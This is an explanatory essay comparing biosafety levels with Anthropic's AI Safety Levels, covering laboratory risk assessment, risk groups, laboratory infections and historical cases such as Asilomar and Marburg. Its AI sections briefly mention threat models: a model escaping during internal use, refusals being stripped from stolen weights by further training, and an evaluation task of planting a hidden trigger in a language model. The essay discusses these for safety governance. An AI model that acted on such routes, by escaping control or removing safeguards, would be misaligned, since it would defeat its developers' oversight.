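# Biosafety levels as a model for AI safety tiers when a model's hazards are found only after training

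## What are biosafety levels, and how did AI developers come to borrow them?

A biosafety level (BSL) is a set of precautions for laboratory work with microbes and toxins. It covers how people work, what equipment separates them from the organism, and how the laboratory is built. American guidance has four levels, from BSL-1, the least strict, to BSL-4, the strictest, and a laboratory chooses a level before work begins. Laboratories had worked this way for decades when Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, adapted the idea to artificial intelligence (Anthropic, 2023). It defined "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs), which require stricter safeguards for models that could enable more catastrophic harm. The adaptation is awkward because AI developers often find out what a model can do only after training it, whereas microbiologists usually know a good deal about an organism before they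 work with it.

### The four levels

US health agencies first released the standard American biosafety manual in 1984. The foreword to *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), describes the manual as an advisory document, not a regulation, though it notes that some people use it as one. The levels are cumulative, so each contains the recommendations of the level below and adds to them, according to the *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021) from ABSA International, the biosafety profession's association. A short CDC lesson for laboratory staff gives typical organisms for each level, and *Biosafety Level Requirements*, from the US health department's preparedness office (ASPR), lists the added requirements.

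BSL-1 is for well-characterised organisms that do not consistently cause disease in healthy adults, such as a harmless strain of *E. coli*. Staff wear coats and gloves and work at an open bench. The lab has a sink for handwashing and a door to the rest of the building, but no special barrier.

BSL-2 is for organisms that cause human disease and pose a moderate hazard. The usual example is *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of skin and wound infections. The main addition is the biological safety cabinet, a ventilated enclosure where staff carry out any procedure that could produce splashes or a fine airborne mist. The laboratory also restricts entry during work.

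BSL-3 covers organisms that can cause serious or lethal disease when inhaled, such as *Mycobacterium tuberculosis*. At this level, staff do all work with infectious material in cabinets, and the room itself also acts as a barrier. Its ventilation draws air in from clean areas without recirculating it, and people enter through two self-closing, interlocked doors.

BSL-4 is for dangerous and exotic agents such as the Ebola and Marburg viruses. These agents carry a high risk of airborne infection in the laboratory and cause life-threatening disease, usually with no vaccine or treatment. Staff either work through a gas-tight cabinet or wear full-body suits with their own air supply, kept at a pressure that pushes air out if the suit tears. The laboratory occupies a separate building or an isolated zone with dedicated air and exhaust lines, and everyone showers before leaving a suit laboratory.

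The four biosafety levels are classes of precaution, which ASPR applies to projects. The lead scientist and the institution's biosafety staff and committees choose a level after looking at the organism, the planned procedures and the available vaccines and treatments. Organisms themselves are ranked separately, in risk groups. The same virus can therefore need different levels in different projects. Robilotti, Zeitouni and Orloff (2023), in *Biosafety and biohazard considerations of HSV-1–based oncolytic viral immunotherapy*, describe T-VEC, a weakened herpes virus that doctors inject into melanomas. Its manufacturer recommends BSL-2 for handling more than 10 litres, as in a factory, and BSL-1 for research with small volumes.

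### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Most are large language models, programs that take in text (and often images) and produce text, computer code or commands to other software. A model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them arithmetically with the input. A capable model differs from a useless one of the same design mostly in its weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model.

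The weights start out more or less random. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer's computers run through an enormous body of text, cut into short pieces called tokens. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software then computes a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is zero if *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. For each weight, the software works out whether a slight increase or decrease would have reduced the penalty, then shifts the weight slightly in that direction. After trillions of tokens, and weeks or months on thousands of chips, the model can continue almost any text plausibly.

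Such a model is not yet much use as an assistant. In post-training, developers fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller and more selective body of material, such as examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge the model's answers, and training shifts the weights towards the kind they prefer. Developers also set the model problems whose solutions a computer can check, such as in mathematics or programming, and reinforce whatever led to success. They also teach the model to refuse harmful requests during post-training. To release the model, some companies run it on their own machines and let customers reach it through a chat window or a programming interface, while others publish the weights for anyone to download.

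Nobody writes abilities into the model by hand. The formula −log *p* has no term for chemistry, persuasion or breaking into computers. A model that predicts the next line of a virology paper well has presumably learned some virology, since doing so lowers the penalty, but no engineer decided how much, and nobody can yet get a full list of the model's skills by inspecting its weights. Developers influence its abilities by choosing the data, the size of the model and the training tasks, but they have to run the model and test it to find out what those abilities are.

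### Anthropic's safety levels

Anthropic introduced its tiers in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023 and which the company rewrote in 2026. The general approach came from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and ARC Evals, a group that tests models for dangerous abilities, who were already developing a framework of that name. Anthropic described its tiers as "modeled loosely" on the US biosafety standards for laboratories. The policy covered only catastrophes, which Anthropic defined as events on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. If Anthropic became able to build stronger models before it could meet the matching safeguards, it would pause training or delay release. In its announcement, the company said it hoped other frontier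 developers would adopt the scheme too, so that they would compete to solve safety problems.

The table below condenses the levels as they stood in 2023.

| Level | Dangerous capabilities | Containment measures (for storing the weights) | Deployment measures (for using the model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Obviously no risk of catastrophe: a language model from 2018, or a system that only plays chess | None | None |
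| ASL-2 (Anthropic's models at the time) | Early signs only: for example, information about biological weapons that a search engine would not turn up, but too unreliable to be useful | Security against opportunistic attackers; tests for signs of ASL-3 during training | Good practice of the day, such as published model descriptions, rules on acceptable use and training to refuse harmful requests |
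| ASL-3 | Low-level autonomous capabilities, or a substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse | Security that non-state attackers are unlikely to defeat, and states only at significant expense; tests for signs of ASL-4 | Intensive expert testing of every form of access, automated detection of misuse, controls on internal use |
| ASL-4 | No definition yet; due before the training of ASL-3 models | None specified yet | None specified yet |
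| ASL-5 and above | Blank | Blank | Blank |

The important boundary is between ASL-2 and ASL-3. It is a capability threshold, a stated ability that triggers stricter safeguards when a model reaches it, and it was defined much more precisely for autonomy than for misuse. For autonomy, Anthropic proposed a list of tasks that would each take a human expert roughly two to eight hours, such as planting a hidden trigger in an open-source language model. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and it met the threshold if it passed half the list. For misuse, Anthropic set no numerical cutoff. A model met the threshold if access to it would "substantially increase" the risk of deliberate catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks. The company acknowledged disagreement at every step, from which threats to consider to how large an increase should count.

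A model's level could later fall, because it is set by comparison with a baseline. Anthropic reasoned that if defences against biological attack improved, a model that had needed ASL-3 measures might need only ASL-2. Laboratories do something similar when they take vaccines and treatments into account. Anthropic would not, however, count the existence of equally dangerous models from competitors as a reason to lower the level.

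Each level above the first has two sets of safeguards because Anthropic distinguished two kinds of risk. Deployment risks come from using a model, including misuse by customers or employees. Containment risks come from merely possessing one. Someone might steal a model and use it to make weapons, or a model might escape on its own during internal use. Deployment measures determine when the company may release a model, and containment measures determine when it may train or continue training one.

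This split exists because Anthropic judged that further training, at less than 1% of the original training cost, could almost certainly remove a model's learned refusals. Anyone who stole the weights would therefore get the underlying knowledge, even if the public version refused to share it. So the company assigned the level by what the model could do with its refusals removed, and counted a model as ASL-3 if it was dangerous at any stage of training, including after pre-training but before RLHF. By contrast, the tests before release checked whether experts could still get catastrophic help from the model with its safeguards on.

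"Containment" means something different for an ASL-3 model than for a pathogen. Biosafety levels mainly address accidental exposure. In a tuberculosis laboratory, for example, the airflow and double doors keep the organism from getting out by accident, though laboratories also lock their doors. Anthropic did not think that an ASL-3 model could escape and persist on its own, and its containment measures at that level were mostly meant to keep thieves out.

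In a footnote, Anthropic explained that "ASL-N" primarily names a set of safety measures, as "BSL-N" does, and that "an ASL-3 model" is shorthand for a model whose capabilities call for ASL-3 measures but not ASL-4 ones. But on the same page it defined ASL-2 as "models that do not yet pose a risk of catastrophe", which describes models rather than measures. Biologists have separate labels for the hazard and the response, since they assign an organism to a risk group and a particular job with it to a biosafety level. Using one label for both makes it easy to forget that somebody has to judge which response the hazard requires.

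### What a developer would have to know beforehand

Anthropic identified a weakness in the comparison. The highest biosafety levels cover specific pathogens that exist today, while the AI levels above the company's current capabilities covered systems that nobody had built. It called this "building the airplane while flying it". It promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, and so on upwards, rather than guess at every level. It also expected to need levels beyond ASL-4, whereas the biosafety scale stops at four. Anthropic contrasted the "relatively stable BSL system" with AI, where it would almost certainly have to revise its rules quickly.

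Assigning a particular model to a tier would be difficult even if every tier had a finished definition. In 2023, Anthropic wrote down criteria and safeguards for ASL-3 and promised to have the containment measures in place before training an ASL-3 model. But whether the next model would be one depended on abilities that training had not yet produced. The company planned to forecast those abilities, and the likelihood of reaching the next level, before each training run, but stated that these forecasts were not hard commitments. It did commit to a schedule of tests during and after training. Staff at a tuberculosis laboratory, by contrast, know which bacterium they will be handling and that it spreads through the air, so they can have the inward airflow running before the first culture arrives.

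Assigning a tier in advance requires some knowledge that bears on the hazard. Laboratory staff typically know the organism, its record of infecting people and the procedures they plan to use. An AI developer about to start training knows the data, the planned amount of computation, the model's design and the abilities of earlier models. The questions are whether this knowledge determines, or at least narrows down, which dangerous capabilities the new model will have, and which safeguards the developer should have in place while the rest remain unknown.

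## How does a laboratory decide which level an organism needs?

Laboratories start with lists that match organisms to biosafety levels, then work out the level for each project by assessing its risks. CDC describes the core principle of the US biosafety manual, the BMBL, as "protocol-driven risk assessment" (a protocol is the written plan for a piece of work), because no single document could list every combination of risks and precautions. The assessment relies mostly on facts about the organism that other people have already established.

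### The six steps

The 2020 edition of the manual divides this work into six steps. ABSA International notes that they follow the "plan, do, check, act" cycle used in management.

The lead scientist first considers what harm the organism could do to someone if the laboratory took no precautions. This depends on whether it can infect a healthy adult, how ill people get, and whether a vaccine or treatment exists.

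The laboratory then considers its procedures. The main hazards are the concentration and volume of the material, the use of needles and blades, and anything that throws droplets into the air, such as shaking, blending or centrifuging samples. Fine droplets are especially troublesome because they stay airborne, reach deep into the lungs, and usually go unnoticed by the person who made them.

In the third step, the scientist picks a biosafety level and often adds further precautions that the work needs. For example, someone working with a respiratory virus in a BSL-2 laboratory might also wear a respirator.

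Others then review the plan before work begins, including a biosafety professional, an expert on the organism, and the institutional biosafety committee, a panel that approves such projects. According to Stony Brook University, the manual strongly recommends this review, and regulators or funders may require it. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's biomedical research, published a draft policy with detailed rules for these committees in its *Request for Comment* (2026). A committee would need at least five members, including two with no other tie to the institution, and members could not help approve projects in which they took part or had a financial interest. The committee would also make its own risk assessment rather than only read the scientist's.

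In the fifth step, the laboratory director has to make sure that staff can carry out the techniques safely, recognise hazards and handle an emergency. The director also has to make sure that the safety equipment works, including the cabinet's airflow, because a well-chosen level is of little use without these checks.

The last step, which has no end date, is to review the precautions regularly and update the laboratory's manuals when procedures or equipment change, according to Stony Brook University's *Biosafety Risk Assessment / Risk Groups*. Under the NIH draft, a committee's approval would expire after three years at most, and a scientist would need approval before changing the work in a way that might affect the assessment.

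CDC's *Biological Risk Assessment*, a chapter from an older edition of the manual, names what the assessor is trying to find out: the hazardous characteristics of the material, the activities that could expose someone, the likelihood that exposure would cause infection, and the probable consequences. For one procedure, this amounts to a simple product:

expected harm = P(exposure) × P(infection, given exposure) × severity of the infection

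Committees seldom have good enough numbers to do the multiplication, but the formula helps explain why the organism alone does not determine the level. Severity depends mostly on the organism and the available treatments, while the probability of exposure depends on what people do at the bench. The probability of infection after exposure depends on both the organism and the procedure, since a procedure that releases more of the organism delivers a larger dose. Precautions also act on different terms. A safety cabinet reduces exposure, a vaccine makes infection less likely after exposure, and prompt treatment limits the harm.

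### How biologists measure the hazard

The Federal Select Agent Program regulates the most dangerous pathogens and toxins in the US. Its guidance, *Occupational Health Program*, lists the properties to consider, including the route of exposure, infectious dose, virulence, stability in the environment, ability to spread between people, and availability of vaccines. Biologists establish each of these in a different way.

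To find out how an organism infects people, epidemiologists look at what those who fell ill in an outbreak had in common, such as a meal, a ward or an insect bite. Experimenters can also expose animals through one route at a time. But laboratory work creates routes beyond the natural ones, such as needle injuries, which infect few people outside laboratories and hospitals, and aerosols from centrifuges.

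Scientists usually summarise the infectious dose as the ID50, the number of organisms that would infect half the people exposed. In the simplest model, every organism that enters the body has the same small chance *r* of starting an infection, independently of the rest. The chance that a dose of *D* organisms infects someone is then

P(infection) = 1 − (1 − *r*)^*D* ≈ 1 − e^(−*rD*)

Setting this to one half gives ID50 = ln 2 / *r* ≈ 0.69 / *r*. If the ID50 is 500 organisms, *r* is about 0.0014, and a dose of ten organisms infects roughly one person in 70. A small exposure is therefore much safer than a large one, but in this model every dose carries some risk. Real populations fit the model less neatly because people differ in susceptibility.

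Infectious dose figures come from volunteers (for diseases that doctors can reliably cure), from outbreaks where investigators could estimate the dose, and otherwise from animals, which may respond differently from people. The figures change even for familiar organisms. The 2020 edition of the manual lowered its estimate for *Campylobacter*, a common cause of food poisoning, to 350–800 organisms by mouth.

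The usual measure of severity, the case fatality rate, can be misleading. It is the number of deaths divided by the number of diagnosed cases, so if ten of 100 diagnosed patients die, the rate is 10%. But if doctors missed another 900 mild infections, an infected person's true risk of death was 1%. The rate also falls when patients get better care.

An organism's host range is the set of species it can infect. Researchers establish it by sampling wild and farm animals and by testing whether the organism grows in various animals or in cells taken from them. If an organism that also infects rats or birds escaped, it could persist outside the building without infecting any people. Stability, which is how long an organism survives outside a host, also affects whether it could persist after an escape. *Burkholderia mallei*, the bacterium that causes glanders in horses, can survive for up to 30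 days in water at room temperature.

Evidence on treatments comes from clinical trials and from laboratory tests of whether a drug stops a particular strain from growing. A strain that resists the usual drugs may need stricter precautions than related strains. Risk also varies between people, so a ranking based on healthy adults can understate the danger to staff who are pregnant or have weakened immune systems.

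### Risk groups and agent summary statements

Biologists summarize many of these properties by assigning an organism to one of four risk groups. Organisms in group 1 do not cause disease in healthy adults. Those in group 2 cause disease that is rarely serious and often treatable. Those in group 3 cause serious or lethal disease for which treatments or vaccines may exist. Those in group 4 also cause serious or lethal disease, but there is usually no treatment or vaccine.

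Risk groups can be confused with biosafety levels because the two scales use the same numbers. NIH calls them "related but not equivalent". Scientists often work with a Risk Group 3 organism at BSL-3, but NIH allows a lower or higher level depending on how they will handle the organism and whether they have modified it.

A laboratory cannot assume that a microbe is harmless and put it in group 1 just because it does not appear in the lists for groups 2 to 4. The laboratory has to assess the microbe from its known and possible properties and its relationship to listed organisms. NIH seems unsure how much longer the groups will be useful, and has asked for comments on whether they should remain the baseline for risk assessment, particularly for genetically modified organisms.

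The manual's agent summary statements are closer to a lookup table. Each is a short account of one organism or a group of related ones, covering the disease, how people catch it, known infections among laboratory staff, the hazards of handling it, and the recommended containment. Some include a minimum biosafety level, but only for known, unmodified organisms and certain standard procedures.

Even then, the recommendation may differ by type of sample. CDC's *Agent Summary Statements*, from the manual's previous edition, recommends BSL-2 for blood serum from patients who may have a hantavirus, which people usually catch from rodents. For tissue samples that may contain the virus, it recommends a BSL-2 room with BSL-3 working practices. It also reports that researchers had found the virus's genetic material in patients' blood but did not know whether the blood could infect anyone.

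CDC and NIH revise the statements as evidence accumulates. In the 2020 edition, they moved most handling of samples contaminated with *Burkholderia pseudomallei*, a soil bacterium that causes the disease melioidosis, up to BSL-3. They kept BSL-2 for starting cultures from patient samples that might contain it. An assessment also depends on identifying the organism correctly, and several of the revised statements warn that automated identification machines can mistake one species for another. The new entry on *Brucella*, which people usually catch from livestock, includes infections of staff whose laboratories had misidentified the bacterium.

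### The same virus at BSL-2 and BSL-3

The biosafety level an organism needs depends on the work being done as well as its risk group. A list from the Weizmann Institute places HIV in risk group 3, alongside yellow fever virus and monkeypox virus, but not every hospital that tests blood for HIV needs a BSL-3 laboratory.

The manual recommends BSL-2 for blood, body fluids and tissue from patients, according to a University of Maryland fact sheet (2021). Growing the virus in research quantities and manipulating concentrated virus are riskier. For these activities, and for procedures that may create droplets, the manual recommends a BSL-2 room with BSL-3 practices. Large volumes require a full BSL-3 laboratory.

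The virus's main routes into the body explain most of this. Staff chiefly risk infection through needles, broken glass and splashes, so they need careful handling of sharp objects more than special ventilation. The amount of virus explains much of the rest. If a needlestick transfers a thousandth of a millilitre of blood containing 100,000 virus particles per millilitre, it delivers about 100 particles. The same volume of a preparation a thousand times as concentrated would deliver about 100,000. The fact sheet also says that nobody knows whether infection can occur through the respiratory tract, so it makes sense to be stricter about airborne droplets when they would contain far more virus.

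Canada similarly allows work with HIV at its second containment level if laboratories meet extra requirements, according to the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Biosafety Directive for HIV, HTLV, and Related Simian Retroviruses* (2019).

Tuberculosis is a harder case because the bacterium does spread through the air. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Biosafety Directive for Mycobacterium tuberculosis Complex (MTBC)* explains that many requirements of the third containment level exist to control airborne infection. Laboratories can therefore sometimes do work that creates few droplets, such as diagnostic tests, at a lower level. Similarly, American laboratory staff may handle patient samples at BSL-2 if they avoid creating droplets, but they need BSL-3 to grow and manipulate cultures, which contain far more bacteria.

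The level an organism needs therefore depends on the planned work, whereas Anthropic's original AI Safety Levels did not depend on how a particular customer wanted to use a model.

### Why the WHO moved away from fixed levels

The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes its own manual for laboratories worldwide. Earlier editions also used four biosafety levels. The fourth edition, from 2020, replaced them with three sets of measures: core requirements, heightened control measures and maximum containment measures.

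The core requirements in WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual* cover good microbiological practice, training, building design, waste, protective clothing, equipment, emergency response and occupational health. ABSA International's *Summary of Changes to the World Health Organization Laboratory Biosafety Manual* explains that a laboratory adds heightened measures when its risk assessment shows that the core requirements are not enough. The laboratory can choose the measures that address the risk without adopting everything the next level up used to require. Maximum containment is still used for the most dangerous work.

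To choose a biosafety level, laboratory staff estimate likelihood and consequence separately. WHO's *Risk assessment* defines likelihood as the potential for an exposure or a release outside the laboratory, and consequence as the severity of the outcome, from a symptomless infection to disease spreading through the community. The manual combines the two in a grid, so an unlikely exposure with severe consequences may rank alongside a likely exposure with negligible ones.

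The WHO presented this as a break with the "conventional equation of pathogen risk group and biosafety level". The COVID-19 pandemic had just shown why that equation was a poor guide. People ran rapid tests outside laboratories, technicians ran genetic tests in ordinary laboratories, and researchers who grew the live virus used much stricter precautions. The virus was the same in each case, but testing a swab carries a very different risk from growing the virus in a flask.

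Money was another reason for the WHO's more flexible approach, which it argued would make better use of limited resources. A laboratory with sealed rooms and controlled airflow is expensive to build, and it needs reliable electricity, spare parts and trained engineers for as long as it operates. A country that requires all of this because of an organism's risk group may spend its budget on ventilation that a simple diagnostic test does not need.

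One drawback of flexibility is that two competent assessors may disagree. An inspector can easily check whether a laboratory has the two self-closing doors that BSL-3 requires, but it is harder to check whether someone judged a likelihood correctly. Fixed levels also give builders and funders a common specification. The United States kept its four levels in the edition it published the same year, though it too told laboratories not to choose a level based on the organism alone.

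### What infections of laboratory staff contribute

Some of the evidence behind these judgements comes from accidents. Scientists have published reports of laboratory-acquired infections since 1897, according to *A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific*. Such cases can reveal routes of infection that nobody sees in nature. They are most useful when investigators can reconstruct what happened, but in many cases the cause remains unknown.

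In one of the broadest recent counts, Stuart Blacksell and colleagues searched journal articles and media reports from around the world for infections in laboratories and escapes of pathogens from them between 2000 and 2021. They found 309 infected people, 51 pathogens and eight deaths, and separately counted 16 escapes. (*Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, which summarises the review, gives 309 as the total for infections and escapes together.) About half of the infected people had caught *Salmonella* Typhimurium, which laboratories normally handle at BSL-2. Procedural errors by staff accounted for 69.3% of the events. Three-quarters of the escapes involved organisms in risk group 3.

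High biosafety levels have not prevented every infection. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, the virus infected laboratory workers in Singapore, Taiwan and China. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* traces the cases in Singapore and China to BSL-3 laboratories and the one in Taiwan to a BSL-4 laboratory, and cites them as examples of human error or failure to follow procedures. This is presumably why the fifth step of the American assessment covers the skill of the staff as well as the equipment.

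A smaller Canadian count supports the same conclusion. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine incidents that led to infections, six of them with *Salmonella* or *E. coli*. Most of the people affected were highly educated and had years of experience with pathogens, so inexperience does not explain the accidents.

These two studies don't prove that work at BSL-2 is riskier than work at BSL-3, because far more people work at BSL-2, including students, and neither study counted their hours. US figures come a little closer to giving a rate. From 2004 to 2010, laboratories sent CDC 639 reports of possible releases, and 11 of these involved infections, with no deaths and no spread to other people, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. In 2010, 10,639 people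 in the US had approved access to the most tightly regulated pathogens and toxins. If that number had been the same in all seven years, the rate would be about 1.5 infections per 10,000 people with access per year. This estimate is rough, because some people with access may rarely have handled anything dangerous.

Undercounting is a more basic problem. Blacksell and colleagues could find only publicly reported cases, and they acknowledged that this biased their results. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, another attempt at a catalogue, finds that no earlier list is complete, partly because the case studies behind them rely on people reporting their own accidents. A survey's selection criteria can remove more cases. *Zika Virus Infection During Research Vaccine Development*, which surveyed infections from 2011 to 2020, excluded articles that identified infections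 only in retrospect, from antibodies in the blood, and articles that did not clearly describe the incident. These exclusions make sense for a study of causes, but they leave out many people who never felt ill or never knew how they became infected.

Despite its gaps, the record is useful because an organism usually stays much the same from one laboratory to the next. If a technician catches *Brucella* in one country, staff who handle it elsewhere can learn something about their own risk.

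### The NIH's proposed reforms

American rules may soon change. NIH (2025) announced a Biosafety Modernization Initiative in September 2025, released its draft policy on 19 August 2026, and is accepting comments until 19 October 2026. The final version is due in the autumn, according to NIH's *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026), and the rules would take effect six months after publication.

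The existing NIH Guidelines cover research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. Institutions must follow them to receive NIH funding, whereas the BMBL is only advisory. The draft would extend the binding rules to naturally occurring organisms that cause human disease, toxins, and prions, the misfolded proteins that cause some brain diseases. A university that accepts any NIH money would have to apply the policy to all its biomedical research with these hazards, including projects that NIH does not fund.

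The draft would also change who can approve a lower level of containment. At present, a committee needs NIH's approval before it reduces containment for any project (NIH, 2026). Under the proposal, institutions could decide for themselves about organisms in risk group 2. NIH would still decide the first request to lower containment for a particular kind of work in groups 3 or 4. It would publish its decisions, and local committees could then approve work that NIH had already allowed at the lower level. A single committee member could approve some routine research, such as work with unmodified group 2 organisms. Proposals to work with emerging or novel organisms that have no established risk group or recommended level would go to NIH first.

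Some of the proposals could improve the evidence on accidents. Institutions would have to notify NIH of serious incidents within 24 hours of learning of them. They would also have to publish their incident reports online, including reports of minor incidents that they need not send to NIH. People can currently obtain reports sent to NIH through a freedom of information request. A new national centre would collect voluntary, confidential reports of near-misses and analyse them for patterns. NIH promises not to use those reports for enforcement or funding decisions, unless the incident led to an infection or a release into the environment.

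## What does biosafety do when a hazard is not yet known?

Biologists sometimes work with organisms that nobody has studied, including some first made in a laboratory. They give such an organism a provisional level based on its relatives or its ingredients, then raise or lower the level as evidence comes in. Anthropic contrasted its own levels with a biosafety scale that covers specific, existing pathogens, which describes the agent summary statements but not these provisional levels. Provisional levels have worked best when scientists knew they had something new and could compare it with something familiar. When either condition was missing, scientists have sometimes learned of a hazard only after people fell ill.

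### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy this recombinant DNA inside bacteria, usually *E. coli*, a species that also lives in the human gut. One fear, according to The Scientist's *Another Asilomar?*, was that foreign genes could turn the bacterium into a carrier of cancer. Nobody had fallen ill from such an experiment, but the likelihood of illness was unknown. In July 1974, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences called for a pause in some of the work, and in February 1975 researchers met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide whether to resume.

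*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reported that the participants had found the hazards extremely difficult to evaluate. They still agreed that most of the work should go ahead, with stricter protection at first than they might need later. They matched four types of containment to broad classes of experiment, as the table shows.

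| Containment | What researchers expected | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | A hazard they could assess accurately and believed to be very small | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, prompt disinfection, no eating or smoking |
| Low | A new combination, but probably no more harmful than the original organism | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | Restricted entry, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols |
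| Moderate | A real chance of making something that causes disease or disrupts an ecosystem | Putting DNA from mammals, birds or animal viruses into bacteria | Gloves, inward airflow, hosts that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Potentially severe harm to staff or the public | Some work with disease-causing organisms, or with genes that might make them worse | Air locks, showers, treated air and waste, rigorously tested hosts |

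Researchers could use this scale without knowing how an experiment would turn out, because it depended mostly on where the DNA came from. DNA from mammals and birds ranked above DNA from cold-blooded animals because it was more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. Primate DNA caused the most concern. Once researchers had worked out what a fragment of mammalian DNA contained, they could handle it under the looser rules for purified, well-understood fragments. Berg and colleagues called these designations "interim assignments", which later experience might raise or lower.

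The conference placed more weight on biological barriers than on walls and ventilation. Researchers could put the DNA into bacteria too delicate to survive outside the laboratory, and carry it on molecules that could not spread to other bacteria. Such delicate bacteria did not yet exist in 1975, though several groups were developing them. Berg and colleagues insisted that researchers test them rigorously before relying on them.

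The participants also decided that some experiments should wait because no available containment was good enough. These included copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, copying toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.

NIH turned these ideas into rules in June 1976. Its first Guidelines set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, eight years before the first edition of the biosafety manual. They also set three levels of biological containment for *E. coli*. For some experiments, researchers could use a simpler laboratory if they used a more disabled host. The middle biological level required that no more than one bacterium in 100 million be able to maintain the foreign DNA under conditions like those outside the laboratory.

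The effect of such a host depends on the amount of material. A dense culture contains about a billion bacteria per millilitre. If someone spills one millilitre, the number that can still carry the DNA is at most

10^9 × 10^−8 = 10

A spill of 10 litres contains 10,000 times as many bacteria, so up to 100,000 could still carry it. The same host is therefore a much weaker barrier in a factory than on a laboratory bench.

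Within a few years, scientists found reassuring evidence. In 1977, infectious disease specialists met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, could not plausibly become an epidemic pathogen. Biologists also discovered that most animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot remove, so raw animal DNA would rarely produce working proteins in a bacterium. NIH scientists then tested one of the feared scenarios directly. In a maximum-containment laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, they exposed mice to bacteria carrying the DNA of a virus that causes tumours in mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus.

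NIH began to loosen the rules in 1978 and continued in the early 1980s. The historian Susan Wright later argued that commercial competition and scientists' lobbying also influenced these decisions, and that the researchers had examined only a narrow range of hazards. Nearly half a century of routine use has made the original fears about K-12 look exaggerated. The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) lists most copying of DNA in K-12 as exempt, unless the DNA comes from an organism in risk group 3 or 4.

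NIH kept a strict default for DNA from the most dangerous organisms, those in risk group 4. Scientists who want to put this DNA into harmless bacteria must work at the fourth containment level unless they demonstrate that only a permanently defective part of the organism's genome is present, in which case they may work at the second. The strict rules apply even if nobody has proved that the modified bacteria are dangerous.

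### Engineered organisms

Biologists who alter an organism today rarely know nothing about its hazards, because they can start from the risk group of the parent organism. They then assess how the change might affect the risk. A deletion that cripples a virus may justify a lower biosafety level, while a change that could help it spread, resist treatment or infect new tissues may require a higher one. NIH's August 2026 draft keeps this approach.

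Some organisms have several parents or no recognisable parent. For these, NIH would require at least three analyses. The laboratory would look up the risk groups of all the organisms that supplied genetic sequences, paying particular attention to the highest risk group. It would work out what the sequences might do, such as help an organism cause disease, and whether they might do something together that none does alone. Scientists would initially assume that each sequence works as it did in its original host. If they suspected a combined effect, that could justify stricter containment until they know more.

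The draft distinguishes "emerging" organisms, which are newly found in nature, from "novel" ones, which people deliberately design, including with the help of AI. To ask NIH to set a biosafety level for either kind, the local committee would send a description of the organism, the planned experiments, its own risk assessment and any data showing that the organism had lost a harmful function. The committee could add precautions to whatever NIH decided.

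In older guidance, the US CDC advises laboratories to consider extra safeguards when they lack the information for a clear judgement, but warns that unnecessary safeguards cost money and may tempt staff to get around them. It also acknowledges that important information may not exist for a newly engineered organism, and that several research teams had reported unexpected increases in virulence. The known hazards of the parent organism are therefore only a starting point for assessing the engineered one.

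### Marburg virus and SARS-CoV-2

In August 1967, workers at laboratories in Marburg and Frankfurt, West Germany, and Belgrade, Yugoslavia, fell ill with severe fevers and bleeding. They had handled African green monkeys from Uganda, or the animals' blood and tissues. Vaccine makers used kidney cells from these monkeys to grow poliovirus. At least 31 people caught the disease, and seven died. Some of those infected had never touched a monkey but had contact with patients.

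Staff had not chosen containment for this virus because nobody knew it was there. They took the precautions they thought suitable for monkey tissue, and some worked without gloves. Identifying the virus took about three months. Doctors first had to rule out familiar diseases. Scientists then infected guinea pigs with patients' blood, found the virus, and saw under an electron microscope that its long, thread-like particles resembled no known virus.

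Marburg virus had no known relatives when it appeared, so scientists had little evidence about its hazard beyond the outbreak itself. The virus killed more than a fifth of the known patients and could pass between people, and there was no vaccine or treatment. By 1974, CDC had placed it in its highest hazard class, and laboratories now handle it at BSL-4. When Ebola virus, a member of the same family, appeared in 1976, scientists could use Marburg virus as a known relative in judging Ebola's hazard.

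A laboratory can assign a precautionary level only if someone suspects a hazard. Marburg was one case where nobody did. In another, described by CDC, several laboratory workers caught a virus from mice that had received tumour cells nobody knew were infected. Biologists now regard cells fresh from an animal as a possible source of unknown infections, and NIH's draft would require a biosafety committee to review work with cells that may carry them.

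Scientists had much more information when SARS-CoV-2 appeared. Chinese researchers published its genome in January 2020, within weeks of the first recognised cases in Wuhan. About four-fifths of the sequence matched the SARS virus of 2003, which had killed roughly a tenth of the people known to have caught it and had later infected laboratory staff. The new virus had no vaccine or proven treatment. In February, the WHO recommended BSL-2 for diagnostic work that did not grow the virus, and a containment laboratory with inward airflow for work that did. In June, the European Commission formally placed the virus in risk group 3.

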